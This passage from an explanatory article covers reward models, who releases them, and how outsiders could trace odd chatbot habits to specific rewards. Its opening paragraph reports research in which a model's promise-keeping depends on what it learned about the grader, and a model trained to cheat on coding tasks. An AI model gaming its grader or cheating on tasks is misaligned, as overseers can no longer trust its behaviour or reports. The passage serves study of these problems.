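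In checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, the gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. Gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed small. In the late checkpoint, whether the model kept a promise also depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. To validate the measure, the researchers applied it to a model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tasks. For one coding style, the model's gap was 33 points before that training and 86 after.

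A policy may have an odd habit because the grader rewarded it, or because the policy mispredicts what the grader rewards. Scoring the habit with the real reward would distinguish the two explanations, if that reward is available.

### Who has access to the rewards

NVIDIA released Nemotron-4 340B Reward in June 2024 and a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.1 that October. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released one with its Tulu 3 models in November. So when Christian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "no major industry or nonprofit lab has openly released a reward model", the claim, taken literally, was already out of date. It is more accurate for the companies behind the best-known chatbots. Google and Meta released Gemma and Llama without the reward models that had helped train them, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept theirs private.

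NVIDIA's second release is particularly useful here because the company also published a chat model that it had trained against that reward model, starting from Meta's public Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Outsiders could look for a bias in the reward model, such as a bonus for bold text, and check whether the chat model shows more of it than the original Llama. They could also repeat the training with the bias removed, if they had enough computing power.

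If outsiders could submit text to a commercial chatbot's reward model and get back a score, they could run many useful tests, such as the one comparing "goblin" with a duller word. Lambert called for such access in Interconnects in 2023. He guessed that companies might withhold it because they expected no one to use it, or because it would help competitors copy their models. He thought a reward model carried less of this risk than a base model, since people were already training other models on the outputs of GPT-4 and Claude. Scores from one reward model wouldn't have been enough to explain the GPT-4o case, because it depended on how several rewards were weighted. Tracing the goblins into GPT-5.5 also requires the fine-tuning data.

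Without any of this, outsiders can still compare versions of a chatbot and count words. With open weights, they can also compute log ratios between training stages. Either method can show that training changed something, but not which reward was responsible. For example, a user could have asked ChatGPT the same questions with and without the Nerdy personality and found that most mentions of goblins appeared with it. The user would probably have concluded that the personality's system prompt caused them. But OpenAI also gave a reward only when that prompt was present, and the user couldn't have separated the two effects from ChatGPT's answers alone.
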